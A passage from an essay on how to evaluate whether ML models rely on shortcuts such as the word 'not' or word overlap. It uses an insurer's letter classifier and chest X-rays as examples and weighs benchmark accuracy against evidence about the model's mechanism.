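The result for sentence A is strong evidence that the model uses A, because a model that ignored A could never get both items in a pair right. But the model may still use a shortcut that involves both sentences. Changing A also changes how many words the sentences share, so the developer needs a separate test for word overlap.

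A score of 70% on the fresh items would have meant that either memorisation had inflated the 90% or the new items were harder. It would not have shown that the model uses a shortcut. If *not* had raised the rate of contradiction answers by 40 points, that would have refuted both the named-cue claim and the no-shortcut claim, whatever the other scores were.

The developer can write that the model judged about 91% of statements correctly on a random sample of the insurer's letters. She should also report that *not* makes the model slightly more likely to answer "contradiction", so she can't say that it doesn't rely on the word at all, and that she hasn't tested word overlap. This is a weaker claim than "robust at inference", but the insurer can use it and can see which test is missing.

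### What standard of proof is reasonable?

Some would say the insurer needs only the 500 letters. On this view, a test should match the deployment, and how the model gets its answers doesn't matter if the test predicts the results. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues partly support this view. They argue that if accuracy on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on college linear algebra, the test may be valid for that purpose even if nobody can say whether it measures reasoning or pattern recognition. The Stanford HAI article on chest X-rays also warns that choosing models by tests that don't reflect the intended deployment may reinforce their reliance on spurious correlations.

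Others want evidence about how the model reaches its answers. Bean and colleagues consider this process as important as the correct answer for many of the abilities that benchmarks measure. Two models with equal scores on this year's letters may score very differently on next year's if the layout of the form changes and only one model relies on it. Behavioural tests reveal this reliance only if someone thinks to change the layout.

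These sources don't take either view to its extreme. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues require evidence of construct validity for claims about abstract abilities, and Bean and colleagues also recommend representative samples. Evidence about a model's mechanism also has to pass severe tests. A description of a model's internal states is weak evidence if it would seem to fit any model. An interchange intervention is better evidence, because the model's answer might not change as the description predicts. But outsiders can't run one on most commercial models.

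A sceptic could object that demanding a model without shortcuts makes no sense, because people use them too. A clerk who skims a letter for the first date uses a rule that fails on some valid letters. People in the ConceptARC study also sometimes gave an unintended or wrong rule for a correct grid. If a shortcut is any rule that fails on some valid item, every fallible method is a shortcut, including an expert's. Researchers also disagree about which items are valid. For example, MNLI and SICK use different definitions of contradiction.

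This is a good objection to using claim (c) as a standard for approval. It is much weaker against claim (b), because we can measure how much a model relies on a named cue and compare it with people, as Mikula and colleagues did. A model's shortcuts can also be harmful even though people use shortcuts too. If one of an insurer's 20 clerks misreads every letter that contains *not*, the insurer misreads about 5% of those letters, but it would misread all of them if it replaced all 20 clerks with a model that had the same habit.

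How much evidence to demand depends mostly on how likely the inputs are to change and how much harm a mistake would do. An insurer whose letters change slowly can rely on a random sample, as long as it takes a new one whenever it redesigns its forms. A hospital whose past X-rays often show chest tubes needs more than a random sample of those X-rays. It should also test whether the model relies on the tubes before using it for diagnosis.
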